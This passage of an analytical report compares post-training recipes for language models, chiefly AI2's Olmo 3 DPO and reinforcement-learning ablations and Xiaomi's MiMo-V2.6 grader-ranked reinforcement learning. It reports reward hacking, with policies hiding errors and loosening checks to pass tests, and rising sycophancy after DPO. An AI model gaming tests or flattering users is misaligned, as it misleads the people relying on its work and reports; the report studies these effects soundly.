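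| MiMo-V2.6 | None listed | An agent grades solutions that pass the tests | Throughout reinforcement learning | Tests can't tell a good passing solution from a poor one |

(The reason for Tülu 3 is the one *Olmo 3* attributes to it.)

The three recipes with DPO come from one organisation, so they are closer to one decision than to three.

The order of stages varies even within one company. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA puts RLHF before training on tool use and software tasks, the reverse of the order for Nemotron 3 Super. Bolt's later stages have a different aim, which is to make it better and faster at long tasks with many tool calls. For RLHF, NVIDIA reused a generative reward model (one that writes out a judgement) from Nemotron 3 Ultra. Such reuse can justify keeping a reward model, though NVIDIA doesn't compare it with training a new one for Bolt.

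Some stages exist for engineering reasons. Nemotron 3 Super has a separate stage for software engineering tasks because attempts at them take much longer to generate and would have delayed the shorter tasks.

### Olmo 3 Think, stage by stage

AI2's reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, goes through three stages after it has learned to predict text.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The model imitates about 2.3 million responses, mostly from other reasoning models. AI2 makes two passes over them and merges two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.
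2. DPO. AI2 makes one pass over 200,000 pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response, and Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model, wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared the two responses, because AI2 simply assumed that the larger model's was better.
3. Reinforcement learning. A variant of GRPO trains the policy on about 105,000 prompts. Programs check mathematics, code and precise instructions, while a prompted Qwen3 32B scores chat responses between 0 and 1.

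AI2 added the DPO stage because further imitation was making the model worse. Fine-tuning a development model on the chosen responses alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with weaker ones, raised it to 72.9. The DPO stage teaches the model reasoning more than human preferences, and it used no human labels directly.

The table covers the 32-billion-parameter model. AI2 released it after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

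| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | DPO | 750 steps of RL | 2,300 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning then erased that gain. In smaller experiments, AI2 had found that mixing judged chat prompts into the training protected chat quality while the policy learned to follow precise instructions. That protection evidently didn't hold during the long training run at 32 billion parameters. AI2 also removed the KL penalty from this stage and reported that this caused no overoptimisation, but the drop in the chat score makes that a little harder to accept.

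### Removing the DPO stage

AI2 trained the 7-billion-parameter version with and without each stage to test whether DPO still mattered when reinforcement learning followed it. Reinforcement learning ran for 1,000 steps. The average score covers ten benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Stages | Average | GPQA | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
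| Fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 45.8 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 | 48.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning, RL | 71.9 | 42.7 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 50.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Removing DPO from the full recipe lowered the score by 2.2 points, and removing reinforcement learning lowered it by 1.4. The model seems to learn partly different things from the two stages, because DPO raised the score almost as much when reinforcement learning followed it (2.2 points) as it did on its own (2.6).

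These are single runs, and GPQA accounts for a third of the 2.2-point gap. Without GPQA, the gap is 1.6 points. GPQA is also the noisiest benchmark in AI2's set, with scores that typically vary by about 1.5 points when AI2 repeats the evaluation. The full recipe did better on eight of the ten benchmarks and trailed by half a point or less on the other two.

AI2's explanation is that DPO widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve. Given up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO model solved more problems than the fine-tuned model did. Reinforcement learning can then make those successes more frequent. The explanation is plausible, since GRPO needs some successes to learn from.

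It is less clear whether the advantage would last through a longer run. On one mathematics benchmark that reinforcement learning targeted directly, the policies trained with and without DPO finished with about the same score. The 32-billion-parameter model was still improving when AI2 stopped at 2,300 steps, so a policy without DPO might have caught up on more of the checkable tasks if trained for as long. On AlpacaEval, however, the policy trained with DPO kept its lead for all 1,000 steps.

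In this experiment, AI2 removed the DPO stage without replacing it. The result shows that training on contrasting pairs helped this model, but not whether reward-model RLHF would have helped more or less.

### The pairs mattered too

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, AI2 tested different sources of preference pairs. Its older preference data raised a development model's average score from 51.9 to 55.5. AI2 then switched to a better judge and stronger models to write the responses, and the average was 55.4. AI2 suspected that the responses had all become too good to differ much. Adding responses from weak models, and always using the worst response as the rejected one in each pair, brought the average to 57.4.

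A model trained on preference pairs from a large and a small model, without a judge, scored 57.6, and adding the judged pairs raised the score to 60.4. AI2 describes the two sources as complementary, but about 70% of the gain from combining them came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The mean gain on the other eight was about 1 point.

AI2 limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected chat responses to 100 tokens, because the chosen ones were often hundreds of tokens longer. This made the DPO model more concise but lowered its mathematics scores. After reinforcement learning, however, the concise version was the better model, so a team that looked only at scores right after DPO would have kept the wrong checkpoint. AI2 guesses that shorter reasoning made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed in training.

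Benchmarks can also miss changes that a preference stage makes to a model's behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave in to a user's view after each training stage. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. When each set of pairs was used alone, the large-and-small-model pairs led to a higher rate than the judged pairs, even though they raised the benchmark average slightly more. AI2's own ablations gave no reason to prefer the judged pairs on this count.

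### MiMo-V2.6, a recipe without preference pairs

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. None of the training stages it lists uses a fixed set of preference pairs.

1. Mid-training. After pretraining, the model learns from records of agents at work on software, research and other tasks. Xiaomi includes examples in which the model notices that it was about to cheat and corrects itself.
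2. Supervised fine-tuning. This stage is short.
3. Reinforcement learning. One GRPO run mixes all the tasks. Coding makes up 68% of them and visual design 13%, with the rest split between tool use, cybersecurity and following a long context.
4. Distillation. The model writes its own responses, and specialised teacher models supply a training signal for each token.

Training still uses comparisons between responses, but within the reinforcement-learning stage. For most coding tasks, the policy makes 16 attempts and a grading agent examines them together. The agent can read the code and run further tests. It then ranks the attempts that passed by how precise, minimal and consistent with the rest of the project each change is.

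Suppose that two of four attempts pass. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.5 gives the passing attempts an advantage of +0.5 each and the failures −0.5 each. If the grader gives the cleaner solution a quality factor of 1 and the clumsier one 0.5, their advantages become +0.67 and +0.33. The two still add up to 1, so the ranking moves credit between the passing solutions and leaves the failures alone. (Xiaomi also caps the rescaling, which this example ignores.)

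For some tasks that the policy usually passes, Xiaomi prepares a rubric in advance and multiplies the test result by two scores, one for the solution and one for how the agent worked. A passing attempt with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.72, while a failing attempt gets 0 whatever its scores. The policy can still learn when all 16 attempts pass, because their rewards can still differ. This also limits the effect of a biased judge, whose scores can't raise the reward for a failing attempt.

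Grading took 12.7% of the Pro model's $2.6 million reinforcement-learning bill, or about $330,000. To test whether grading was worthwhile, Xiaomi did two smaller, coding-only training runs of Flash, one with the grader's ranking and one without. Without the ranking, responses grew quickly, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving steadily, whereas with it the pass rate was still rising at step 52. Separate audits found that policies trained without the grader increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to pass the tests.

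This is good evidence for using a judge in addition to tests, at least in coding. It provides little evidence about whether a DPO stage would have helped MiMo-V2.6, because Xiaomi didn't report trying one.

The last stage covers tasks for which Xiaomi found it hard to design reliable rewards, such as scientific research and long game-development projects. For these tasks, Xiaomi fine-tunes the teachers on synthetic demonstrations. Developers once usually used preference data for tasks that are hard to score. Xiaomi's recipe instead returns to imitation, although the student trains on its own responses.

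### What developers leave out

Closed developers rarely publish the order of their training stages, how many comparisons they collect, who labels them, or which methods they tried and dropped. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback is unusually open about the causes of a failure, but it doesn't give the weights of the reward signals or the number of labels behind each one, so outsiders can't tell from it how much of the model's behaviour came from human preferences.

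Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training recipe. DeepSeek's model card for V4 describes training a specialist for each domain with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merging the specialists into one model by distillation. NVIDIA's card for the same model lists the labelling as undisclosed, so it doesn't show whether people labelled any of the data.

Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, writes that DeepSeek's V4 replaces reward models that output a single number with a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Kili says this reduces the need for human annotation, though V4 could still need a few thousand comparisons or a few million. Using a generative reward model would fit DeepSeek's earlier practice. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using V3 itself to judge open-ended answers, and reports that taking a majority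 of six votes raised V3's RewardBench score from 87.0 to 89.6.

AI2 publishes its data and code, but some training details are still missing. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2's training stages and found that the logged settings of the original reinforcement-learning runs weren't public. The names of AI2's experiments implied learning rates of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $9 \times 10^{-7}$, while its published commands used $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the rerun required choosing one of them.

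### Why a recipe is weak evidence for a method

A recipe shows that a set of stages can produce a good model, but not that each stage was necessary. Developers often include a stage for reasons that have little to do with how well it works.

Developers take much of any recipe from earlier work. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how AI2 adapted its Tülu 3 recipe, developed on Llama 3.1, and found that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates. For the 32-billion-parameter version, AI2 tried five learning rates for DPO. A search like that can find the best way to run DPO, but it can't show whether another method would have been better. For Olmo 3, AI2 kept its old reinforcement-learning training code because generation was the bottleneck, and it followed earlier work in making a single pass over the DPO pairs. Xiaomi's distillation stage likewise extends one from its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical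 Report* (2026).

Some choices depend on what was available. AI2's older way of making preference pairs needed responses from many different models, but few open models published their reasoning, so for Olmo 3 Think it used one strong model and one weak one. It also reused the small model's reinforcement-learning data for the large one because it lacked the time and compute to design a new mix. These decisions were sensible under those constraints, but a team with more models or more time has no particular reason to copy them.

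Few developers publish the alternatives they rejected, partly because testing them is expensive. AI2 says the cost of reinforcement-learning runs kept it from testing every combination of data and algorithm. Staff judgement partly substitutes for those tests. AI2 started Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that staff preferred when they tried it. It then chose the final model partly through another round of hands-on testing.

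Developers also disagree about whether to train on all tasks at once. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that doing so is more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in stages. Xiaomi also mixes its tasks in a single run, while DeepSeek trains its V4 specialists separately and merges them afterwards. All three companies have produced strong models, but with different data, budgets and starting points, so comparing the models' quality doesn't show which approach is better.
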